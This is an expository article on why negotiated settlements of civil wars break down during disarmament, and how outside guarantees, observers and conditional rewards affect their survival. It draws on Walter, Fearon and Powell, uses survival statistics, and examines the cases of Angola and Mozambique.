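# Third-party guarantees and the survival of civil war peace settlements

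## How civil wars end and how the survival of peace is measured

A civil war is an armed conflict inside a recognised state between its government and at least one organised group that can fight back. Some civil wars end in victory for one side, others die down without a formal end, and a minority end in a negotiated settlement, an agreement between the warring sides on political and military terms for ending the war. Many of these settlements collapse, often soon after they are signed. For about three decades, political scientists have studied why this happens and whether outsiders can prevent it, especially through a third-party guarantee, which is an outside power's promise to protect the parties or punish violations while the settlement is carried out.

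According to the leading theory, third-party guarantees matter because former enemies who agree to share one state must give up their separate armies, and a side without an army can neither punish a breach nor survive an attack. Testing this theory requires counting settlements and measuring how long each one lasted, both of which depend heavily on definitions.

### What counts as a war, and as its end

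*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997), which much of the later research builds on or argues with, takes its definition of civil war from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of wars. A conflict had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, take place within a generally recognised boundary, involve the national government as a principal party, and include effective resistance by both the rebels and the government. The last condition excludes one-sided massacres. Forty-one wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 qualified.

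The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) sets a far lower threshold of 25 battle deaths and applies it to each pair of opponents separately. If a government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in each contest, UCDP records no conflict, even though 40 people died in total. The threshold changes how many conflicts are counted. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts with a state on one or both sides, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, and only 13 of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths.

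Victory can be hard to distinguish from a negotiated settlement because losers sometimes sign documents too. Walter counts a war as a decisive victory when one side gets its opponent to stop fighting without making major concessions in return, so she treats talks about when and how the loser will hand over power as surrender rather than negotiation. UCDP similarly counts a side as beaten if the enemy destroys it, or if it capitulates or publicly gives up.

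A ceasefire stops the fighting, temporarily or permanently, but may leave the dispute unresolved. It can be a one-sided verbal declaration or a long written text. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, about 20 per conflict, which suggests that a ceasefire alone seldom ends a conflict. If a fuller agreement immediately follows a ceasefire, UCDP codes that agreement as the conflict's ending.

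IDOS's *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), a briefing paper from a German development institute, reports that armed conflicts end more often in unclear circumstances than in victory or a negotiated settlement, which are commonly assumed to be the only two outcomes. In the unclear cases, the fighting stops without a winner or a signed agreement. UCDP codes these separately as "low activity". Walter's data include only decisive victory and successful settlement, so a war that faded away fits neither category.

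### From talks to a single army

A settlement usually passes through similar steps, though their order varies. The parties meet face to face and agree a ceasefire. They negotiate the political future of the country (who governs, by what rules, and with what protection for the losers of the next election) and what will happen to the troops, then sign an agreement. Implementation follows. During demobilization, fighters gather at agreed assembly points, hand in their weapons and disband, often with programmes to help them return to civilian life. A transitional government or an election produces a new authority, which builds a single national army and police force, often from men who were fighting each other a year earlier.

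The 1979 settlement in Zimbabwe illustrates this sequence. Under the Lancaster House Agreement, Patriotic Front rebels were to gather at assembly points near their areas of operation. Many of these points were close to the borders with Mozambique and Zambia so that the rebels could flee if they had to. Certain Rhodesian military units were to disband, a new civil police force was to be created, and the whole population was to vote. A Commonwealth force of 1,200 stayed until the new government was in place.

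A settlement can fail at any of these points, and researchers who start the clock at different points get different failure rates.

### How often settlements happen, and how often they fail

By Walter's count, 8 of the 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 (20 percent) ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of interstate wars. But the parties held formal peace negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and in 94 percent of those cases they drafted at least a ceasefire accord.

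Much of the difference between 17 and 8 comes from a coding rule. Walter counted a settlement as successful only if the combatants drafted it through real bargaining, the opposition remained intact as a bargaining party, and the war stayed over for at least five years. She chose five years to see whether a settlement would outlast the first general election, and because it was the most common threshold in the literature. If the parties signed a treaty that broke down sooner, she coded the war by its eventual military result. This rule applies to the wars in Greece, China, Jordan, Vietnam, Laos, Chad and Uganda, where the treaties all collapsed within a year. Her table lists all seven wars as decisive victories.

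If treaties that broke down within five years are counted, 15 of the 41 civil wars, or 37 percent, reached a settlement, and 7 of those 15 settlements, or 47 percent, failed. Walter's rule excludes these early failures, which gives a settlement rate of 20 percent and a five-year failure rate of zero. The 20 percent figure shows how often an agreement ends a civil war for good, but a rebel leader who wants to know how dangerous it is to sign one needs the 47 percent figure. Counting the failed treaties also narrows the gap between civil and interstate wars, to 37 against 55 percent, if the interstate figure includes treaties that later broke down.

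About half (51 percent) of the civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992 led to formal negotiations. Of those negotiations, 62 percent produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of those bargains. The parties therefore signed and carried out a bargain in about a third of negotiations, or roughly one civil war in six. The 62 percent includes only agreements with both political and military terms, not bare ceasefires, which helps explain why it is so much lower than the 94 percent above.

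The political scientists Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild count many more settlements, 38 between 1945 and 1998, of which 14 failed within five years. They include settlements that failed, and their period covers most of the 1990s. Walter left out the well-known peace deals in Mozambique, El Salvador, Cambodia and Bosnia because none had reached its fifth anniversary when she wrote.

Fourteen of the 38 settlements failed, or 37 percent. University of Birmingham's *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence*, a policy brief on research funded by the United States Institute of Peace, gives a similar rate: one-third of conflicts within states recur within five years of a peace accord. The similarity is reassuring, but the 37 percent is imprecise. If the 38 settlements were a random sample, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 23 to 53 percent, which includes both the brief's one-third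 and the 47 percent from Walter's recoded cases. One can object that the 38 are nearly all the cases there were, not a sample. Walter raised the same objection to significance tests on her own 41 wars but ran them anyway, arguing that the coding of such cases is inexact and the period limited.

The number of relapses also depends on how a relapse is defined. A study that sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths will find fewer than one that sets it at 25. Relapse is also harder to measure in countries with several rebel groups, because a government may make a lasting peace with one group while another fights on. When one pair of opponents signs an agreement and violence between the others declines to low activity in the same year, UCDP codes the whole conflict as ending by agreement. If violence between another pair escalates after the agreement, UCDP bases the outcome on the last active pair.

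### Counting agreements instead of wars

Some datasets use the agreement document as their unit of analysis. UCDP's Peace Agreement Dataset dates from 2006, and Högbladh explains in *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts* that its makers wanted to record agreements whether or not the conflict ended. This lets researchers study failures alongside successes. PA-X, which PeaceRep researchers at the University of Edinburgh maintain, is larger. PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* reports 2,257 agreements from 1990 to the end of 2025, including 63 signed in 2025. The Peace Accords Matrix at the University of Notre Dame tracks which provisions of comprehensive accords the parties carry out after signing.

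The PA-X totals count agreements rather than settlements. Of the 63 agreements in 2025, 30 came from Colombia's peace processes and 11 from eastern Congo, including eight between the Congolese and Rwandan states. Five were between Thailand and Cambodia. Wise, in *Gender References in Peace Agreements in 2025*, excludes the purely local agreements, which leaves 54 from 17 peace processes. The database covers more than 180 processes since 1990, so a typical process produces about a dozen agreements, many of them partial. A war can therefore appear in the data many times before it ends, or without ending.

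The choice of database can change a study's findings. Kapshuk (2021) compared UCDP's agreement data with PA-X and concluded that two published studies would have reached different findings if each had used the other's source. PeaceRep reports in *New data reports highlight the changing nature of peacemaking* that agreements are becoming fewer, more fragmented, shorter and less ambitious, and that formal, structured peace processes are no longer the norm. Failure rates from the comprehensive settlements of the twentieth century may therefore be a poor guide to the deals of the 2020s.

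### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

The five-year test is simple, but it discards information. It treats a settlement that collapses after three weeks the same as one that collapses after four years, and it excludes a settlement that is only three years old, as it did Mozambique's and Bosnia's. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation stops before any collapse. The researcher knows that the peace lasted at least three years, but not how much longer it will last.

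Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes censored cases for as long as they are observed. Suppose researchers follow ten settlements. Two fail in the first year, so 8 in 10 survive it. Two of the remaining eight were signed only a year before the study ended, so they are censored after their first year. Of the six still observed, one fails in the second year, so 5 in 6 survive it. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 8/10 × 5/6, or 67 percent. Counting the two censored settlements as successes would have given 70 percent, and excluding them would have given 62.5 percent.

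The method assumes that censored settlements face the same later risk as those that stay under observation. If recent agreements are less comprehensive than older ones, that assumption is doubtful, and the estimate of long-run survival comes mostly from the older ones.

Most studies of guarantees compare risks. The hazard at a given moment is the rate at which settlements that have lasted until then break down. A hazard ratio is the factor by which some feature, such as the presence of peacekeepers, multiplies the hazard. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half the risk of breakdown at any moment, and 2 means double.

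A hazard ratio does not by itself say how many settlements survive. For that one also needs the survival rate of the comparison group, S₀. If h₀(t) is that group's hazard at time t, its chance of surviving to time T is

S₀(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h₀(t) dt).

Let a feature multiply the hazard by the same factor HR at every moment. The integral is then HR times as large, and the survival rate with the feature is

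S₁(T) = exp(−HR × ∫₀ᵀ h₀(t) dt) = S₀(T)^HR.

The table therefore raises the comparison group's survival rate to the power of the hazard ratio, using three starting rates. The middle rate, 63 percent, is the share of settlements that lasted five years in the count by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild. It is only illustrative, because some of their 38 settlements had guarantees and others did not.

| Hazard ratio | S₁ if S₀ is 40% | S₁ if S₀ is 63% | S₁ if S₀ is 90% |
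|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 79% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 81% |

Halving the hazard prevents 23 failures per hundred settlements where peace is fragile and 5 per hundred where it is already fairly safe. In the middle column, it cuts the failure rate from 37 to 21 percent, a reduction of less than half. Each end of a confidence interval can be converted to a survival rate in the same way. In that column, an estimate of 0.5 with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.2 corresponds to survival rates from 91 down to 57 percent, which leaves open the possibility that the feature does slight harm.

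A percentage cut in probability differs from a hazard ratio. The Birmingham researchers report that United Nations leadership together with provisions for including women reduces the probability of recurrence by 37 percent. Taken as a relative cut from their one-third baseline, that brings recurrence down to about 21 percent. A hazard ratio of 0.63 would bring it to about 23 percent, a negligible difference. With a baseline of 90 percent, however, the relative cut would bring recurrence down to 57 percent, while the hazard ratio would bring it to 77 percent.

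The conversion holds only under proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout. This is a strong assumption for peace settlements, because peacekeepers may cut the risk sharply while they are present and not at all once they leave. A single ratio would then average over two different periods, and the formula could mislead about both. A ratio of 0.5 means that peace lasts twice as long on average only if the hazard is constant over time, which looks unlikely given that seven of Walter's treaties failed within their first year.

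## Why settlements break down when armies disarm

Two states that sign a peace treaty can both keep their armies. If one cheats, the other can resume the war from roughly the same position, or perhaps a better one, since it has had time to rest its troops and restock. The parties to a civil war cannot protect themselves this way. A country with one government needs a single army, so the rebels have to disband theirs, the government has to dissolve or merge much of its own, and a common administration takes over the territory that each side held. Walter bases her theory on this difference, arguing that each side gives up its means of enforcing the settlement by carrying it out. She notes that even states that surrender unconditionally seldom have to go this far.

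States can also make a treaty safer with buffer zones, early-warning systems, alliances or trade. These measures are of little use to former civil war enemies, who are about to share the same territory and the same barracks. For months or years after the signing, they are without some or all of their old forces, and the country still has no neutral police force or courts to protect them. The prospect of being this vulnerable undermines the settlement before disarmament begins. Even a sincere promise to respect the treaty does little to reassure the other side, which can see how much the promiser would gain by breaking it. Frightened parties also treat small violations, such as a hidden store of rifles, as preparations for an attack.

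Political scientists call the breakdown of settlements during disarmament a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to comply. In *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, Walter (1999) describes this as a security dilemma in reverse. In the ordinary security dilemma, a state that arms to defend itself alarms its neighbour, which then arms too. When armies disarm after a civil war, each side grows more nervous as it hands in weapons and less willing to hand in more.

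### Disarming step by step

The parties could try to disarm in small, matched steps so that neither gets far ahead. They could also recruit the new national army before dissolving the old ones. Walter gives three reasons why such plans do not remove the danger.

The most basic problem is that even if the parties postpone disarmament and divide it into stages, a side eventually becomes unable to defend itself alone. An opponent who means to attack only has to wait until then, so a side that knows this has good reason to stop disarming before that point.

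Her second reason is that people will accept little risk when a mistake would mean annihilation. A disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe may still be unacceptable to the people it would leave unarmed. Their beliefs about their own safety matter at least as much as the plan's actual quality.

Lastly, new institutions cannot yet offer the protection that the old armies gave. The new courts and police are untested, the politicians who design them often have no experience of handing over power, and the first officials come from the two warring sides and may keep their old loyalties. Whoever gains control of these institutions can use them for repression.

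Weapons are easy to buy and hide, so a side can appear to disarm by sending soldiers home and handing over its heavy arms while keeping its best regiments ready. Walter points out that a side can't easily prove its good faith by disarming first. A gesture big enough to convince the enemy would leave that side open to attack, and a safer gesture would prove little because a side that planned to cheat could make it too.

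### A numerical example

Suppose a government and a rebel movement are fighting over a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting will destroy 30, so each side can expect 35 from continuing the war (half of the remaining 70). A treaty that splits the prize equally would give each of them 50. But once the rebels have disarmed, the government can attack and expect to get 80 instead of 50, which leaves the rebels with 0 and destroys the other 20. The rebels can work this out before they sign, so they fight on, and each side can expect only 35.

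No division of the 100 would satisfy both sides. The government will keep the treaty only if its share is at least 80, and the rebels will sign only if theirs is at least 35, for a total of 115.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) derived a condition of the same form for states. He reasons that because war destroys lives and resources, there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, so an explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach it. In one of his illustrations, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to have that peace. Repeated dealings often support cooperation between rivals, but they do not help here because a dead man cannot retaliate.

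In his formal version the prize is worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if the other side does, and the war costs the two states c_A and c_B. State A will leave a bargain alone only if it gets at least p_f − c_A, and state B only if it gets at least 1 − p_s − c_B. No division satisfies both when these two amounts add up to more than 1, which happens when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

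In this model, no bargain is self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. This is true even though each side fully understands the other and neither is bent on conquest.

Fearon also argues that a declining state may start a preventive war against a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked. The same reasoning applies to rebels. Even if they are sure that nobody will massacre them, they may expect the government to rewrite the treaty once they can no longer resist, taking back ministries or land or cancelling the promised elections.

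Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that first-strike advantages, preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory share one mechanism. Bargaining fails when power shifts too far and too fast. He compares the shift with the bargaining surplus, which is the part of the prize left over after each side has received what it could secure by force. If future gains count as much as present ones, bargaining fails when

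(what the government can secure after the shift) − (what it can secure now) > surplus.

In the example, the government can secure 35 now and 80 after the rebels disarm, a shift of 45. The deal fails because this shift is larger than the surplus, which is 100 − 35 − 35 = 30. This test is equivalent to the earlier condition, 80 + 35 > 100.

All of this assumes that the government can take back whatever it concedes. A deal becomes possible if the value of an attack to the government falls far enough below 80. If a guarantor reduced that value to below 50, an equal split would hold. If the rebels kept enough troops to reduce it to 60, a treaty that gave the government between 60 and 65 would hold, though the rebels would get less than under an equal split.

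So far the rebels have known that an attack will come. Usually they would have doubts, since some governments mean to keep their word and others could not organise an attack. Let q be the probability of an attack and L the value to the rebels of suffering one. They sign if

50(1 − q) + Lq ≥ 35.

If being attacked is worth 0 to the rebels, they accept any risk of it up to 30 percent. But an attack on a disarmed movement may mean the death of its leaders and reprisals against its supporters, which is far worse than getting no share of the prize. If being attacked is worth −300, the limit falls to about 4 percent, and the rebels refuse Walter's plan, which is 95 percent safe. Even a treaty that gave them the entire prize would raise the limit only to about 16 percent. The figure of −300 is arbitrary, but the comparison shows why a negotiator may fail to win the rebels' agreement by improving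 the political offer.

### When small steps are enough

Powell's mechanism also allows a more hopeful view of gradual disarmament than Walter's. He discusses Fearon's 1996 model, in which two states bargain over land and each piece of land makes its new owner stronger. As long as small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger side demands a little more each time, always just less than would make resistance worthwhile. Disarmament in small steps could work the same way. The weaker side would peacefully grow weaker at every step, so it would need real benefits along the way to make the process worth starting.

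In the model, war breaks out when a small transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell finds that war is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. With d at 30 percent, as in the example, the government's chance of winning would have to jump by 43 percentage points, say from 50 to 93 percent. He considers jumps of this size unlikely when the sides are trading land. They seem likelier with disarmament, since a few thousand men can hold a mountain region only if they are armed. Walter claims that such a jump exists when she describes a point of no return. Its size probably varies between wars, because guerrillas who can collect new rifles across a border lose less by disarming than a movement that depends on artillery and fixed bases.

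### When the failures come

If fear of disarmament causes settlements to fail, they should fail early, before or during demobilization. The record fits this. Walter reports that in the seven wars whose treaties collapsed within a year, the parties had carried out the terms only in part or not at all. Her 1999 article lists five wars in which the parties reached a settlement but did not implement it, even though it leaves out agreements limited to a ceasefire, an amnesty or the withdrawal of foreign troops.

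This timing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a party that signed only to gain time would also go back to war before giving up its weapons. The theory is also hard to test because it predicts that parties will refuse to disarm when disarming is dangerous, so the attacks on disarmed opponents that they are supposed to fear should rarely occur. The content of the negotiations is more informative. If the parties have settled their political quarrel and then spend years arguing about protection, fear of the transition is a plausible reason.

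### Angola and Mozambique

Angola's Soviet-backed government, led by the MPLA party, had fought the US-backed rebel movement UNITA since independence in 1975. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* recounts that during failed talks in 1989, UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, said he needed to keep American support because "you don't negotiate with weak people."

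In May 1991, Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in Portugal. Their troops were to gather in assembly areas and either go home or join a single national army before elections the following year. The United Nations sent a few hundred military observers, who could report violations but not stop them. When Angolans voted in September 1992, neither side had finished demobilizing. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the first round of the presidential election, which both UNITA and the United States had expected him to win. He alleged fraud and took UNITA back to war within weeks.

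At further talks in 1993, UNITA refused to start demobilizing until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. Walter cites this as a sign that the rebels needed a guarantee, but a movement with no wish to disarm could have made the same demand with little to lose. Angola got a lasting peace only in April 2002, after government troops had killed Savimbi, so the war's end was closer to a victory than to a bargain between equals.

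UNITA's return to war after Angola's 1992 election fits the commitment theory in one respect. UNITA had lost the vote and would soon lose its army, and it fought while it still could. But its leader had expected to win, and his disappointment explains the timing equally well.

Mozambique's civil war looked hard to settle. In 17 years it killed an estimated 900,000 people and drove more than three million from their homes. FRELIMO, the governing party, and the RENAMO rebels began talks in July 1990. RENAMO's stated aims were multiparty democracy and recognition as a legitimate party. In December 1990 FRELIMO accepted a constitution that allowed for both, and in January 1992 it agreed to proportional representation. But the two sides did not sign a peace treaty until October 1992.

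Walter followed the talks through 20 rounds and found that most of the bargaining concerned what both sides called guarantees. They argued about who would supervise the ceasefire, who would run the country until the elections, and whether the government would dissolve its security service before the rebels demobilized. In August 1991, RENAMO broke off the talks, claiming that it would be suicide to accept a solution its opponent could so easily manipulate.

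Two concessions ended the deadlock. By August 1992, FRELIMO had accepted outside enforcement of the transition. Less than a month later, the leaders agreed that each side would supply 15,000 soldiers to the new army, that a joint commission would oversee the government's security forces, and that RENAMO could stay in the regions it held until the elections. They signed the treaty two weeks later. Neither side began to demobilize until about 6,000 UN troops arrived, and neither had disarmed by the elections in October 1994.

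FRELIMO's Joaquim Chissano won the presidency and refused to give RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, a place in the government. RENAMO responded by keeping its authority in the five provinces where it had won a majority. But it did not return to war, and the peace lasted until clashes began in 2013.

Observers have offered other reasons for the 1992 settlement: a military stalemate, the loss of foreign aid after the Cold War, a severe drought and persistent mediation. Walter replies that each of these had been present earlier without producing peace. A drought in 1983 killed about 100,000 people, for instance, and several countries had tried to mediate since 1985. She argues that the combination may have led the parties to negotiate, but it does not explain why the talks lasted 27 months. That is a fair point, but long talks do not prove that the parties feared an attack. Negotiators also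 stall to get better terms, and a movement that wants power can present its demands as a need for security.

RENAMO and UNITA both lost elections while they still had weapons, but only UNITA went back to war. RENAMO had half of the new army, provinces of its own and thousands of peacekeepers nearby, while UNITA had a few hundred observers. The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to guarantees. UNITA could pay for a war by selling diamonds, whereas RENAMO had lost much of its foreign support, and the outside powers that had intervened in Mozambique broadly backed the settlement there. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes. Mozambique also only partly supports the theory, because its settlement succeeded without full disarmament, which Walter considers the most dangerous step.

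### Hidden information and stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts two main explanations for war between rational opponents: commitment problems and private information. Private information can lead to war because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the enemy does not, and each has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even, while Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could not correct them without giving away its plans. Similarly, rebels can prove their strength only by bringing their fighters and weapons out of hiding.

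Private information explains the start of a war better than its length. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years, the fighters on both sides of an insurgency usually know each other's strength and tactics well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. A failure to find acceptable terms also does not explain why parties resume fighting after they have signed a settlement.

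However, new information may emerge after the signing. In Angola, UNITA and its American backers overestimated its support among voters. They learned this from the election, and the treaty became worth much less to Savimbi than he had thought when he signed it. The settlement also suffered from weak enforcement, so a failure of information and a failure of enforcement can both help explain the same collapse.

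Uncertainty can also prevent a secure peace when neither side is hiding anything. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, models a government that offers rebels a share of the country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will become. Both then find out, and either can reject the deal and fight. If the possible changes in strength are large enough, no division guarantees peace. A government facing moderate uncertainty offers the rebels more to keep the peace, but above a certain level of uncertainty it offers less and accepts the risk of war. The model has only one round of bargaining and no outside intervention, and it describes a possible mechanism without measuring how often it operates.

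Another explanation is that some stakes are indivisible. Only one person can be president, and a holy city or a capital may seem impossible to share. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much, because most disputes involve several issues and one side can compensate the other. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. In the example above, war is worth 35 to each side. If they tossed a coin for the whole prize instead, each would get 50 on average, because the toss destroys nothing. They fight only because the loser would not accept the result. An election for a powerful presidency is similar, and Angola's collapsed when the loser refused to accept it. In Powell's view, indivisible stakes make the commitment problem worse but are not a separate cause of war.

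### Leaders who do not want the peace

Some parties may never intend to honour what they sign. They negotiate because a foreign patron insists, their supporters are tired of war, or they need time to rearm. In a 1997 article, the political scientist Stephen Stedman called actors who work to undermine a peace process "spoilers". If spoilers cause most failures, promises of protection will do little good, because spoilers do not break settlements out of fear.

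Walter objects that insincerity does not explain when parties will carry out a settlement, and that breaking a public promise harms even a party that never meant to keep it. But her data cannot show how common insincerity is, because she tried to exclude talks that the parties held in bad faith, and took signs such as a readiness to accept supervision as evidence of sincerity. This is a sensible way to test whether sincere parties can fail to make peace, but it removes many of the cases that would support the rival explanation.

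Walter treats each side as a single actor, but leaders' interests can differ from those of their followers. Powell sketches a model in which the faction in power chooses war because fighting improves its chances of staying in power. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rebel leader controls his movement's entire share for as long as he leads it and gets nothing afterwards. If he is sure to remain leader after a victory, war is worth 35 to him. An equal treaty is worth 50 multiplied by his chance of remaining leader in peacetime, so he will reject it if that chance is below 70 percent, even though the treaty is better for his movement.

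A leader's followers would gain by promising him a comfortable future in return for peace, but once he has given up his army they have little reason to pay. He therefore resists peace partly because his own side cannot commit to keeping its promise. Paying him in advance can help. According to the political scientist Donald Rothchild, whom Walter cites, payments from British business interests were one reason Dhlakama agreed to the settlement in Mozambique. Neither payment nor a guarantee of his safety would persuade a leader who values war for its own sake or will accept only total power.

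Foreign governments can also be spoilers. A state that armed one side during the war can arm it again, and if the other side has disarmed, the balance of power shifts abruptly. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* examines agreements signed between 1985 and 2004. In 67 percent of the countries studied, more than one foreign state had supported a side in the war. Peace lasted longer where political and economic relations between these backers and the post-war state improved, and less long where different backers' relations with the country changed in different ways. The study treats these relations as signals of how satisfied each backer was with the settlement. Better relations may also be a result of lasting peace, since governments tend to trade and cooperate more with a country whose peace already looks secure.

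## What a guarantor does: force, observation and conditional rewards

In the worked example, a government that has promised the rebels half of a prize worth 100 can expect 80 if it attacks them once they have disarmed, which is 30 more than it keeps by complying. An outside power can offset that gain by threatening to punish an attack, or by rewarding the parties for as long as they comply. It can also watch both sides, so that each quickly learns whether the other is cheating. Walter (2002), in *Committing to Peace*, argues that settlements need a third party willing to "enforce or verify" demobilization. That phrase covers both a heavily armed occupation force and a team of unarmed inspectors, so we cannot tell from the success of guaranteed settlements which activity kept the peace.

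### How large a threat has to be

Suppose the government believes that a guarantor will punish an attack with probability g, and that the punishment will cost it L. (L is now the government's loss, not the rebels' payoff from being attacked.) On average, an attack is then worth 80 − gL. The government will keep to an equal split if

50 ≥ 80 − gL, which means gL ≥ 30.

A weaker threat can still support a less equal treaty. If the government gets 65, the most the rebels would concede, it prefers peace as long as gL is at least 15. If gL is below 15, no division the rebels would accept makes the government prefer peace.

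Punishment can deter an attack even if it is uncertain. If the guarantor would reverse the attack completely and take away all 80, a 37.5 percent chance that it will act is enough to protect the equal split, and about 19 percent is enough for the 65–35 split. But if it would only impose sanctions that took 20 from the government, even certain punishment could not protect the equal split.

Troops can also lower the 80 directly by making an attack less likely to succeed, or they can make an attack less deadly for its victims. Rebels who value being attacked at −300 will tolerate only about a 4 percent risk of attack. If a guarantor could get most of them out alive and raise that value to −50, they would tolerate 15 percent. An escape route can therefore persuade rebels to sign even if it does not deter the government.

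The guarantees that Walter examined in her 1997 article varied greatly in strength. Some 14,000 American troops backed Lebanon's 1958 agreement, whose only political provision was a four-member coalition cabinet. Nicaragua's 1989 agreement gave the Contra rebels 23 development zones that they could police themselves, and the Sandinistas kept command of the army after losing the election. In that case, 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers were enough. Walter concludes that treaties with few internal protections needed the strongest outside guarantees. This fits the condition above, since a side gains less by attacking an opponent who can still resist. However, she drew the pattern from only six guaranteed settlements.

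### Small forces as trip wires

Instead of keeping enough troops in the country to defeat an attack, a guarantor can station a small force where an attacker would have to kill its soldiers to reach the disarmed side. Strategists call this a trip wire. It adds little to L, which depends on the army the guarantor could send later, but it raises g, because a government finds it harder to stay out of a war in which its own soldiers have died.

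Suppose the guarantor's main army could inflict a loss of 100, but the local government thinks there is only a 10 percent chance the army will come. Then gL is 10, too little for any treaty. If a few hundred soldiers in the rebels' camps raised the chance to 40 percent, gL would be 40, more than enough for an equal split.

Walter contrasts Britain's trip-wire force in Zimbabwe with Syria's 1976 deployment in Lebanon, which was large enough to put down renewed fighting without reinforcements. She counts the Lebanese settlement as a success, although most histories date the end of that war to 1990. She suggests that guarantors can strengthen the signal by placing troops at assembly areas, borders and munitions stores, and by getting approval at home in advance for further action.

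A trip wire is useless if the attacker can go around it or if no larger force stands behind it, and a guarantor that loses soldiers may decide to leave. The force must also convince both the government and the rebels. The government's estimate of g determines whether it attacks, but the rebels disarm only if they trust that this estimate is high enough. A force can therefore be enough to deter the government and still leave the rebels too frightened to disarm.

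### What observers can change

Former enemies constantly have to interpret events that may be harmless. A government battalion that moves towards a rebel camp could be preparing an attack or chasing bandits. Suppose the chance that an attack is coming in a given month is 3 percent. The government moves troops in 80 percent of the months when it is planning an attack, and in 20 percent of the other months for innocent reasons. When the rebels see a movement, the chance of an attack rises from 3 to 11 percent. The rebels who will tolerate only 4 percent then have reason enough to go back to war, but in 89 cases out of 100 the alarm would be false.

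Suppose that outside inspectors visit the battalion and judge its purpose correctly nine times out of ten. If they report that it is harmless, the chance of an attack drops to 1.4 percent, and the rebels can stay in the treaty. If they report preparations for an attack, the chance rises to 53 percent. This warning helps only if the rebels can still collect weapons or flee, or if someone else will act on it. Observation alone is therefore least useful late in disarmament, when the danger is greatest.

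Observers also make a threat more precise. A guarantor with poor information may punish a government that has kept its word. If it does so with probability e, keeping an equal split is worth only 50 − eL to the government, and the deterrence condition becomes

(g − e)L ≥ 30.

With g at 0.6 and L at 60, the threat is sufficient if the guarantor never makes this mistake (0.6 × 60 = 36). It fails if e is 0.2, because (0.6 − 0.2) × 60 is only 24. Good inspectors raise g and lower e, so they can make an existing threat work without more soldiers.

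The best-known test of such treaty provisions is Mattes and Savun's *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (2010). They argue that the two sides may remain very uncertain about each other's military strength after the fighting stops, and that this uncertainty can restart the war. A treaty can reduce it by providing for international monitors, requiring both sides to give military information to a third party, and having outsiders verify that information. In 51 settlements between 1945 and 2005, they found that these provisions significantly reduced the risk of a new civil war.

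Giving the information to an outsider lets a side prove its strength without exposing it to the enemy, the difficulty that Fearon identified. But the result may not be an effect of information, because parties that agree to open their barracks may already have intended to comply, and monitoring brings in foreigners whose presence may itself deter an attack.

In *Q&A* (Legatis 2011), the political scientist Page Fortna describes another use of observers. Without them, she says, a party that suspects a violation must either ignore it and risk looking weak or respond in kind and risk escalation. Peacekeepers who investigate complaints against both sides give it a third option. This matters most for small violations, such as an unauthorised roadblock, which no guarantor would send an army to punish but which could together lead to war if each side retaliated.

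### Rewards that depend on compliance

A promised benefit can have the same effect as a threat. If an outsider offers the government a benefit worth B, and would withhold it with probability g after an attack, an equal split holds when gB is at least 30. Benefits for the rebels also help. If they receive 10 from donors on top of their share, they can accept 25 of the prize instead of 35, which leaves more for the government. If donors were certain to withhold everything after a breach, benefits worth 15 in total would make some treaty possible, however the donors divided them between the two sides.

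Timing is crucial because donors cannot withhold money they have already paid. If they hand over 25 of a promised 30 before the rebels finish disarming, they have only 5 left to restrain the government when it is most tempted to attack. Donors also have to pay for a reward when it works, whereas a threat is expensive mainly when it fails.

For *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (2022), Matanock and Lichtenheld collected data on the use of conditional incentives in UN-led peacekeeping missions between 1989 and 2012. They define these incentives as political, economic and legal benefits that depend on compliance with the peace process. In El Salvador in 1992, for example, the rebels could become a lawful political party only if they demobilized. Outsiders can also threaten penalties, as the UN did in January 2006 when it warned of sanctions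 against those who obstructed the peace process in Ivory Coast.

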